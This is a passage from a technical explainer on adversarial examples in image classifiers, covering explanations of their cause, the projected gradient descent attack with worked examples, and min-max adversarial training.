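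Intuitively, such a short step changes each hidden unit's input by only a small fraction of its usual size. Few units therefore switch between zero and a positive output, so the gradient changes little over the step.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to networks of any constant depth whose layer widths do not differ too much. In their proof, the adversarial examples arise because these networks compute functions very close to linear. Some limit on depth is necessary, because some very deep random networks have a good chance of computing an almost constant function, which a small step can't change much.

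Both theorems assume independent Gaussian weights, but training makes the weights dependent on one another. A random network also hasn't learned to give correct answers, so the theorems describe its sensitivity rather than its error. They show that a nearly linear network can be fragile before it has learned anything, but not whether training could remove the fragility.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin constructed a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity isn't always enough to produce them. Their images are 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separates them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To change the label of an image from the black class, an attacker has to make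 the right half lighter than mid-grey, and a person would then also say that the image had moved towards the other class.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote only that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples in high dimensions, so this toy problem doesn't contradict what they wrote. But it shows that linearity alone isn't enough to predict which classification problems will have adversarial examples.

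Tanay and Griffin also disputed the evidence from logistic regression on 3s and 7s. The perturbations in that experiment are large enough to see, and the weights look much like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. Perturbations of ImageNet photographs are faint and look like noise, so Tanay and Griffin doubted that the two cases have the same cause.

Their own explanation starts by observing that images of a given kind vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A classifier's decision boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance with almost no effect on how real images are labeled, but the tilt brings the boundary closer to all of them. They measure the tilt by the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. If the boundary passes through the midpoint of that line, the distance from a class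 average to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the angle.

In one example, the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but it cuts the distance from a typical point to the boundary to about 16% of what it was.

Overfitting can make a classifier tilt like this. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise, so no classifier could generalise with less than 2.5% error. With regularisation, the SVM's weights stayed within 3° of the line between the class averages. Without it, the SVM fitted every noisy training image by tilting about 87°, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations could then change its classifications. On the MNIST digits, the angle rose from about 4° under the strongest regularisation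 to 83° under weak regularisation, while test error was lowest at an intermediate setting.

A linear classifier can have adversarial examples that resemble those of deep networks, but whether it does depends on how training sets its weights. This counts against linearity as the main cause. The calculation behind the sign step still holds, since FGSM works perfectly on a tilted linear classifier. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesised that something similar happens in deep networks, and they did not know how to regularise deep networks well enough to test it. Regularisation did not always protect even linear models. When they rescaled the MNIST pixels with a standard preprocessing step (PCA whitening) before training, the regularised SVM had 1.5% test error, but a change of about $10^{-18}$ in pixel distance was enough to fool it.

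### How linear trained networks are

A ReLU network is exactly linear, up to a constant, as long as none of its units switches between zero and a positive output. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this fact in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* to test the claim that trained networks are nearly linear at the scale of an attack. Their algorithm divides a straight line through image space at every point where the network's linear formula changes, so the network is exactly linear on each piece.

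One test compared the line from a test image to its misclassified FGSM version with a line of the same length in a random direction. If the original and adversarial images lay in the same linear piece of the network, the line between them would cross no boundaries between pieces. It crossed many, and usually more than the random line did. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, the median ratio of pieces along the FGSM line to pieces along the random line was 1.78, and the middle half of images had ratios between 1.60 and 2.02. On MNIST the median was 1.36, and for about a quarter of the images the FGSM line had no more pieces than the random line.

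A function with many linear pieces can still be nearly straight if their slopes are similar, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece along the way. The average error was more than 250%. They concluded that the linear approximation is poor in these regions and that their results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

That conclusion is too strong for FGSM, which depends on the sum of the gradient entries along one fixed direction, where errors in individual entries can cancel. Suppose all 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image have magnitude 1 at the start, so that the aligned sum is 3,072, and each entry later picks up an independent random error of typical size 2.5. The typical error in the sum is then 2.5 × √3072, or about 139, which is less than 5% of the original sum. Real errors are unlikely to be independent,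 so this is only an illustration, but it shows how the loss can rise at a nearly steady rate even when the error in the gradient is large.

Measurements of how much attacks raise the loss give the linear account more support. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a one-to-one relationship between a network's average gradient norm and its vulnerability, which they take as strong evidence that the first-order term dominates in practice. A reasonable interpretation is that trained networks are not linear between an image and its adversarial version, but the linear approximation still predicts average damage fairly well. The approximation can be much less accurate for a single image, and Salvatore and colleagues point out that a purely linear account does not easily explain why attacks with several gradient steps work better than attacks with one.

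### What "too linear" can mean

On CIFAR-10, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robust networks were more linear than a standard one, the opposite of what would be expected if excessive linearity made networks fragile. Along FGSM directions, the standard network had 1.48 times as many linear pieces (median) as a network trained on PGD examples, and 3.37 times as many as one trained with DiffAI, a method that aims for provable robustness. The MNIST results were mixed. The standard network had 3.05 times as many pieces as the DiffAI network, but only 0.88 times as many as the PGD-trained network. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or is a side effect.

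Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) went further in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* and trained networks to be more linear on purpose. They measured the largest departure from linearity within the budget:

$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| L(x + \delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top g \right|$$

where $g$ is the input gradient at $x$. By the triangle inequality, no permitted δ can change the loss by more than $\epsilon\|g\|_1 + \gamma$. A network is therefore safe if its loss is both flat (small $\|g\|_1$) and straight (small γ), and their training objective penalises departures from both. The resulting ImageNet network had 47% robust accuracy at 4/255 under a strong white-box attack, which they reported as better than the best earlier result, and training was considerably faster than ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 they matched the best earlier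 results at 8/255.

This experiment shows that "too linear" conflates two properties, straightness and steepness. A constant function is perfectly linear and perfectly robust. The linear classifier is vulnerable because its score is steep when the slopes of all the pixels are added up, and making the score less straight helps only if it also makes it flatter. The output of an RBF unit shrinks with distance from its template, so its non-linearity does flatten the response. Other kinds of non-linearity make the loss jagged, so adversarial examples still exist but the gradient at the image no longer leads to them. This can happen when a network trains on one-step attacks.

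Even the remedy from 2014 fits this reading. To first order, the loss on an FGSM example is $L + \epsilon\|g\|_1$, so an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples has the loss

$$\tfrac12 L + \tfrac12\left(L + \epsilon\|g\|_1\right) = L + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_1$$

as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show. The extra term penalises steepness. Nothing in it asks the network to be less linear. "Too steep in too many directions at once" would be a better description of the fault than "too linear", though it raises the question of why training produces such steep functions in the first place.

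### Predictive features that people do not see

Some explanations of adversarial examples contradict the linear one. In *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) attribute them to functions that fit the training points but oscillate between them. They fitted polynomials to two labelled points, 0 and 1. One family changed sign once between the points, as it should, while another fitted both points equally well but changed sign many times. If they are right, adversarial examples result from too much curvature. Their evidence comes mostly from polynomials and small networks, however, and they concede that their account can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between different network designs.

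The best-known rival explanation is easier to reconcile with linearity. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy rewards it for using them, even though people don't notice them.

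Their main test used a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person, such as a picture of a dog labeled "cat". They picked a random new label for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it that label, and stored it under the new label. They then trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

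The perturbations might have shifted visible features slightly towards the new label, which could account for part of the 63.3%. A second version of the experiment always used the next class in the list as the new label, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned only from the visible features of these images would label every dog in the test set a frog and misclassify every other class in the same way. The new network still got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to classify real images.

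According to Barati and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues also found that removing the non-robust features from the training images made networks less vulnerable but less accurate.

Non-robust features and linearity can both be part of the explanation, since non-robust features give a network a reason to put weight on the small changes that add up in the linear explanation. The relabelling test is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that adversarial examples in deep networks come from overfitting. If the perturbations exploited only accidents of the training set, a new network couldn't learn from them to classify test images it had never seen. Tanay and Griffin's account allows for a boundary that tilts because tilting improves accuracy, but they hypothesised that the tilt in deep networks comes from overfitting.

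### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, examine superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs, and that it stores more features than it has neurons. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many interfering features so that they all push the target feature the same way. If the $i$-th feature has activation $\delta_i$ and overlaps with the target by $\epsilon_i$, the total push is $\sum_i \delta_i \epsilon_i$, which is the 2014 sum with features in place of pixels.

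Gorton and Lewis first tested this on small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When each feature is active only rarely, such a model packs more features into the same units, which is called superposition. They trained 30 models with different rates of activity and attacked each with an ℓ2 change of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, apart from a dip where the models arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarially training the same models reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

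In real networks, the researchers could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not whether superposition affects robustness. No method exists for setting the amount of superposition in an image classifier, so they compared ResNet18 networks that had been through adversarial training at different budgets. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's outputs using a small number of active features. With the same number of active features, the reconstruction was better for more robust networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition.

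Gorton and Lewis could think of no other way that robustness would improve the reconstruction. But superposition could fall without having caused the network's fragility. Adversarial training may teach a network to drop non-robust features, and a network with fewer features to store will have less superposition as a by-product. The small models are some evidence against this explanation, because in them a change in superposition came first and vulnerability followed, but they involve no images and no hidden patterns for an attacker to exploit.

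The relabelling test can't distinguish between the two accounts either. Gorton and Lewis attribute its result to interfering combinations of useful features in adversarial perturbations, which a new network can learn from. Their theory depends on the assumption that features add up linearly inside the network, so it doesn't compete with linearity.

### The size of the region assigned to a class

Salvatore and colleagues study how much of image space a network assigns to each class. They estimate the dimension of the region containing all inputs that the network places in a class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. They compute the samples' participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If the samples varied equally in 20 directions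 and not at all in the others, the ratio would be 20.

For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a single class it was about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment", since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a region that extends in nearly every direction must pass close to every image, so an attacker can reach it by changing any image only slightly.

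Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension. In the most robust networks, the dimension averaged about 250, still far above that of real photographs. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the dimension ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class, and samples from the regions looked like noise. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the deer region had a dimension of 80, and a sample from it was recognisable as a deer.

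The sampling method may produce part of this correlation. A fragile network confidently assigns noise to a class after only a tiny change, so its samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network needs larger changes, which add structure to the samples. The participation ratio may therefore partly measure how far the search had to move from the starting noise, which is close to what robustness means.

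Their theoretical model also predicts distances much larger than those in real attacks. It treats a class region as an ellipsoid and predicts that the squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid fills all 3,072 dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but a perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. The model gets the direction of the effect right, but something else must explain why adversarial examples are so close.

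Salvatore and colleagues present their account as an alternative to the linear one, but the two overlap. A linear classifier with two classes divides image space with a flat boundary, and the region on each side extends in every dimension of that space. Large class regions are therefore expected in a linear model, so finding them in a deep network doesn't by itself show whether they result from near-linearity or something else.

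## Projected gradient descent, the attack in many steps

FGSM takes one step based on the gradient at the original image, and that direction may stop increasing the loss partway through the step. An attacker can instead take a short step, recompute the gradient at the new point and repeat.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced this attack as the "basic iterative method" in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Each step moves every brightness value by one level in the direction of the gradient's sign. The program then clips any value that has moved more than ε levels from the original or left the range from 0 to 255. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This is enough to reach the edge of the ball and keeps the computation manageable.

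They also tried a targeted version, which steps towards the class the network considers least likely for the image. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" tested FGSM, the basic iterative method and the least-likely-class attack on Inception v3, a standard classifier, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM at perturbation budgets below 48 pixel levels. The least-likely-class attack made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

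The paper is best known for a physical test in which Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photos automatically and classified them. The table gives the results for randomly chosen images, 102 per row. The last column covers images that the network classified correctly when clean but wrongly after the attack, and gives the share that it classified correctly again once they were printed and photographed.

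| Attack | Budget (levels) | Accuracy on digital files | Accuracy on photos | Attacks undone by printing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| FGSM | 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
| Least-likely class | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

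The attack that reduced accuracy most on the digital files reduced it least on the photos. With only 102 images per row, gaps of a few points mean little, but the pattern was stronger in a second test. For that test, Kurakin and colleagues picked images that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence after the digital attack. At a budget of 16, the network classified 5.1% of the FGSM photos correctly, compared with 60.0% for the basic iterative method and 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. They suggest that iterated attacks find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values that printing and photographing change.

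An attacker who expects the image to be printed can try to design a perturbation that survives printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with budgets of 2 to 16 levels and found that printing destroyed the perturbations from ordinary FGSM and iterated attacks. When the attack computed its loss from the classifier's predictions on the photographed printout, accuracy on the photos fell to zero in many cases.

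### The algorithm with a random start

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the iterated attack is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constrained optimisation. It is called "descent" because it minimises the negative loss, which is the same as maximising the loss. Their version starts from a random point in the ball, and Carlini and colleagues regard it as otherwise nearly identical to the basic iterative method.

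For an image $x$ with label $y$ and an ℓ∞ budget ε, PGD runs as follows:

1. **Start.** Add to each value of $x$ a random number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and call the result $x^0$.
2. **Gradient.** Compute the input gradient at the current point, $g^t = \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)$.
3. **Step.** Move every value by the step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign: $z = x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g^t)$.
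4. **Projection.** Replace $z$ with the nearest point in the ball. Under the ℓ∞ norm this means clipping each $z_i$ to the interval from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$, and then to the valid brightness range. The result is $x^{t+1}$.
5. **Repeat** lines 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps.
6. **Restart** from line 1 with a new random point, as often as the attacker can afford. The image counts as a failure if any run ends in a misclassification.

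Each step takes as much computation as a whole FGSM attack, so running 100 steps from each of 20 starting points takes 2,000 times as much.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two values, and let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to them. Each change must stay between −1 and 1, and the loss, measured relative to the original image, is

$$L = a + 0.2b - 1.5ab$$

The gradient is $(1 - 1.5b,\; 0.2 - 1.5a)$. At the original image, (0, 0), it equals (1, 0.2), so FGSM raises both values by 1. Under the linear approximation, the loss would rise from 0 to 1.2. But at (1, 1) the product term subtracts 1.5, so the loss falls to −0.3.

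PGD with α = 0.5, started at (0, 0) to make the comparison simple, takes this path:

| Step | Point ($a$, $b$) | Loss | Gradient at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.2) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.225 | (0.25, −0.55) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1.3) |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 1.65 | (1.75, −1.3) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 2.3 | (2.5, −1.3) |

The first step goes in the same direction as FGSM. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient for $b$ has become negative, so PGD reverses direction in that coordinate. From the third step on, the gradient pushes $a$ beyond 1, and the projection clips it back. The attack stays at (1, −1), where the loss is highest in the square, because the gradient there points out of the square in both coordinates.

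The corner (−1, 1) is also a local maximum, with a loss of only 0.7. The gradient there is (−0.5, 1.7), which again points out of the square, so PGD can't leave. A run that starts at (−0.5, 0.8) ends there. With α = 0.5, a uniformly random start leads to the better corner about 63% of the time and to (−1, 1) about 19%. The other 18% of starts reach neither because the step is too long. From (0.5, 0.8), for example, the attack moves to (0, 0.3), then back to (0.5, 0.8), and repeats this cycle forever. Halving α to 0.25 lets this run reach (1, −1). Restarts help with both problems. The chance that five random starts all miss the better corner is less than 1%.

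On real networks the extra steps make a large difference. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had standard training and 95.2% accuracy on clean images, using a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 32.7% under FGSM, 4.1% under 7 steps of PGD and 3.5% under 20 steps. PGD examples computed on a smaller, separately trained network reduced its accuracy to 10.9%, which is still lower than under FGSM with the network's own gradient.

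### Choosing the step size, the number of steps and the restarts

Mądry and colleagues use the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose. In the worked example, the gradient for $a$ varies from 0.25 to 2.5 along the path. If each step were proportional to the gradient, an α that suited one point would be far too large or too small at another. A sign step always moves every value by α.

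The steps must cover enough distance to explore the ball. An attack needs at least ε/α steps to reach the edge from the centre, and may need up to twice as many to cross from one side to the other after a random start. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 with 40 steps of 0.01, which can move each coordinate by at most 0.4 in a ball 0.6 wide. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 levels with steps of 2 levels, taking 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test, where further changes to the settings made little difference. Steps of a quarter of the budget remain common. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of this size with three restarts on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and found that the loss levelled off before the last step.

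No number of steps is enough for every network. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps until the curve flattens, then checking that doubling the number doesn't produce more adversarial examples. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks with a step size of 1/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they mention cases that needed a million. They also argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

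Most successful attacks finish much sooner. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 robust models from RobustBench with up to 1,000 steps of ε/4 per image. When PGD succeeded, the median number of steps was three for 11 of the models and two for the other. Nearly all the computation went on images on which the attack never succeeded. On those images PGD often fell into a cycle, as in the worked example, but on the edge of the ball rather than inside it. One cause is a maximum just outside the ball, which the attack keeps stepping towards from either side while the projection keeps moving it back.

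Once PGD returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same steps forever, because the next step depends only on the current point. Doldo and colleagues therefore stop the attack at the first repeated point. This cut the number of steps by about 90% on four of the five ImageNet models and did not change the measured robust accuracy. On two of the four CIFAR-100 models it saved less than 2% of the steps, since most runs on those models did not enter a cycle within 1,000 steps.

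Another way to avoid cycles is to shorten the steps as the attack proceeds. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points during the run. According to *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), Auto-PGD halves the step if too few of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) found that fixed-step PGD levelled off quickly, while Auto-PGD kept improving and ended with higher loss and lower robust accuracy.

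Doldo and colleagues got a different result on seven CIFAR models. On three of them, the two attacks gave robust accuracies within about a point of each other, but on the other four, fixed-step PGD gave accuracies 7 to 11 points lower than Auto-PGD. Such uneven gaps look more like an effect of the setup than a general ranking, and Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without tuning it. It is safest to try more than one step size. On one defence that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined in 2020, tripling only the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%.

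The value of restarts also varies between networks. Mądry and colleagues measured it on an MNIST network that they had trained against PGD:

| Steps | Starts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

In the CIFAR tests by Doldo and colleagues, using the steps saved by cycle detection for new random starts lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points. Many more restarts may still lower it further. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps from one start. With 1,000 restarts it fell to 52.9%, though this figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10 random starts. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues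 that purely random starts are inefficient because the starting directions that lead to successful attacks are not evenly distributed.

### The ℓ2 version

With an ℓ2 budget, the step and the projection both change. The attack steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and if the perturbation becomes longer than ε, it shrinks the whole perturbation back to length ε:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

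Under the ℓ2 norm, if the budget is 0.5 and a step brings the perturbation to length 0.8, the projection multiplies every entry by 0.625. Clipping under the ℓ∞ norm changes only the entries that exceed the budget in size. The ℓ2 step also moves pixels with larger gradient entries further.

Mądry and colleagues tried ℓ2 attacks on the MNIST network that they had trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and it kept quite good accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. But the attacks may have missed many adversarial examples, so there is reason to doubt that the network was that robust. According to Carlini and colleagues, the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. For more than half of the digits, a point halfway to that image is within 4.5 of both, and any label the network gives that point is wrong for at least one of them.

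### The loss surface in 2017

The worked example has two local maxima with very different losses. The loss of a deep network might have a vast number of local maxima, and a PGD run could then easily stop at one with a relatively low loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this on networks with standard training and on networks trained against PGD. They took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points around each image until the loss levelled off.

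The runs ended at many different points. The distances between these points were close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball, which is about 1.4 in ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the angles between them were close to 90°. The loss dipped along the straight line from one end point to another, so these were separate maxima, but even at the dip the loss was well above its value at a random point in the ball.

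Some of the adversarial perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation would predict that they lower the loss. The same is true of the corner (−1, 1) in the worked example, where the predicted change in loss is −0.8 and the actual change is +0.7. No attack that relies only on the gradient at the original image could find these perturbations.

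Although the peaks were far apart, their heights were similar. For each image and network, the 100,000 final loss values formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues compare this to the common belief that the training loss, as a function of the weights, has many local minima of nearly equal value. If the peaks are about equally high, it doesn't much matter which one PGD reaches.

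### The "first-order adversary" conjecture

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the clustered loss values that no such attack will find much better local maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other first-order attack, which is why they trained networks on PGD examples. They compare this to cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power. They considered it useful to limit the attacker to first-order methods because nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses them.

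"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist. Random restarts would rarely find a peak that can be reached from only a tiny part of the ball. If one start in a million led to such a peak, 100,000 starts would miss it about 90% of the time. The study also covered only ten images.

Attack runs that end with similar losses can still produce different labels, because a small difference in loss can decide whether the network classifies an image correctly. This may be why restarts lowered accuracy on the MNIST network even though final losses tend to cluster. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) attacked their own adversarially trained MNIST network. Its robust accuracy was 95.2% with the usual 40 steps, but larger and more numerous steps reduced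 it to 92.7%, and 10,000 restarts reduced it to 88.0%.

Some networks don't show this clustering. Mosbach and colleagues repeated the histogram test, with 10,000 restarts per image, on a network trained with a different defence. If the correct digit's probability falls below 10%, another digit must be more likely, so the network misclassifies the image. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee this. The conjecture is therefore much more likely to hold for networks trained against PGD than for networks whose defence distorts the loss surface. Testing with PGD can make some of those distorted networks look much more robust than they are.

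Methods that don't follow gradients show that PGD misses some adversarial examples. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used an exact solver to determine whether each MNIST test digit had an adversarial example for one classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The solver found one for 4.38% of the digits and proved that none existed for the rest. Across the networks in the paper, it found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) searched the linear pieces of a ReLU network directly. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) extended the method to larger networks in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Their attack gave robust accuracies similar to PGD's in some cases and significantly lower in others.

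The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, so neither result contradicts it. They do limit its value as a security guarantee, since an attacker can use other methods. For the robust models on RobustBench, the gap between PGD and stronger attacks depends on the dataset. Robust accuracy under the fixed-step PGD of Doldo and colleagues was within 1% of the result from RobustBench's stronger set of attacks for all but one of the ImageNet models, and within 3% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the difference was as much as 7%, which is large for models whose robust accuracy under PGD was only 39–48%.

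## The first networks trained against projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples in 2017. They stated the goal of the training as a single optimisation problem, and papers on adversarial training still use that formulation.

### The min-max objective

In place of the average loss on ordinary images, Mądry and colleagues minimised the average of the highest loss anywhere in the ball around each image:

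$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

𝔼 is the average over images and labels from the same source as the training set, and Δ is again the set of permitted changes. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, and the defender the outer minimisation. The statistician Abraham Wald was already studying problems of this kind in 1939.

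A value of ρ close to zero would guarantee that almost no permitted change could fool the network, whatever attack produced it, because the worst loss in the ball would be small for nearly every image. But PGD can miss the true maximum, so an estimate of ρ based on PGD may be too low.

Training on FGSM examples is a special case. If we replace the loss with its linear approximation, FGSM solves the inner problem exactly.

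A later criticism is that the objective uses cross-entropy, while a defender cares about misclassified images. Up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error rate, so training that lowers it also lowers the bound. But an attacker who raises it doesn't necessarily cause more errors. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other labels. The loss is 1.20, and the prediction is still correct. Another perturbation leaves the correct label with 0.45 and gives 0.55 to a single wrong label. The loss is 0.80, but the prediction is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation.

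*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker a different objective from the defender's. For each wrong label, the attacker maximises the amount by which that label's score exceeds the correct label's, then keeps the most successful result. Cevher reports in lecture slides of the same title that this training avoided robust overfitting, a decline in robust accuracy on test images late in training. Running a separate attack for each wrong label takes nine attacks per CIFAR-10 image instead of one.

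### One training update

No practical method computes the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program alternates between attacking the network and updating it. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with $K$ steps of PGD from a random start, using the current weights.
3. Compute the average loss on the altered images, with the original labels.
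4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as fixed, and move the weights a small way in the opposite direction.

Training uses the clean images only as starting points for the attack, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had given clean and adversarial images equal weight. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per image. Each image already gets a new random start in every epoch, or pass over the training set.

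### What Danskin's theorem permits

The update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, explains why this can still give the right gradient. Write the worst-case loss on one image as

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Suppose that the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights is continuous and that a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum. Then

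$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary weight gradient at the adversarial example, which backpropagation computes. Nobody has to differentiate through the attack.

The toy loss $L = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ shows why. It has one weight, θ, and one brightness value, δ, which lies between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.6, the loss is highest at δ = 0.6, where it equals 0.18. If θ rises to 0.61 while δ stays at 0.6, the loss rises to 0.186. If the attacker also moves δ to its new best value, 0.61, the loss is 0.18605. The attacker's response adds only 0.00005 to an increase of 0.006, because the loss is almost flat in δ near its peak.

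### Where the conditions fail

Real networks meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. The theorem requires the weight gradient to be continuous, but it jumps where a ReLU switches on or off and in max-pooling units, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values. Mądry and colleagues expect no trouble from this in practice, because the points where the gradient jumps have measure zero, so training should almost never land on one.

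The theorem also requires the true maximum, while PGD may stop at a local one. Mądry and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to a smaller part of the ball, where the local maximum is the highest point. A small enough update then lowers the worst loss in that part. This helps if the point is a real adversarial example, but it guarantees nothing about the rest of the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason, but that adversarial training works well in practice against the kind of perturbation used in training.

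The more serious problem is that several perturbations may tie for worst. In that case the theorem gives only the rate at which the worst-case loss changes as the weights move in a direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

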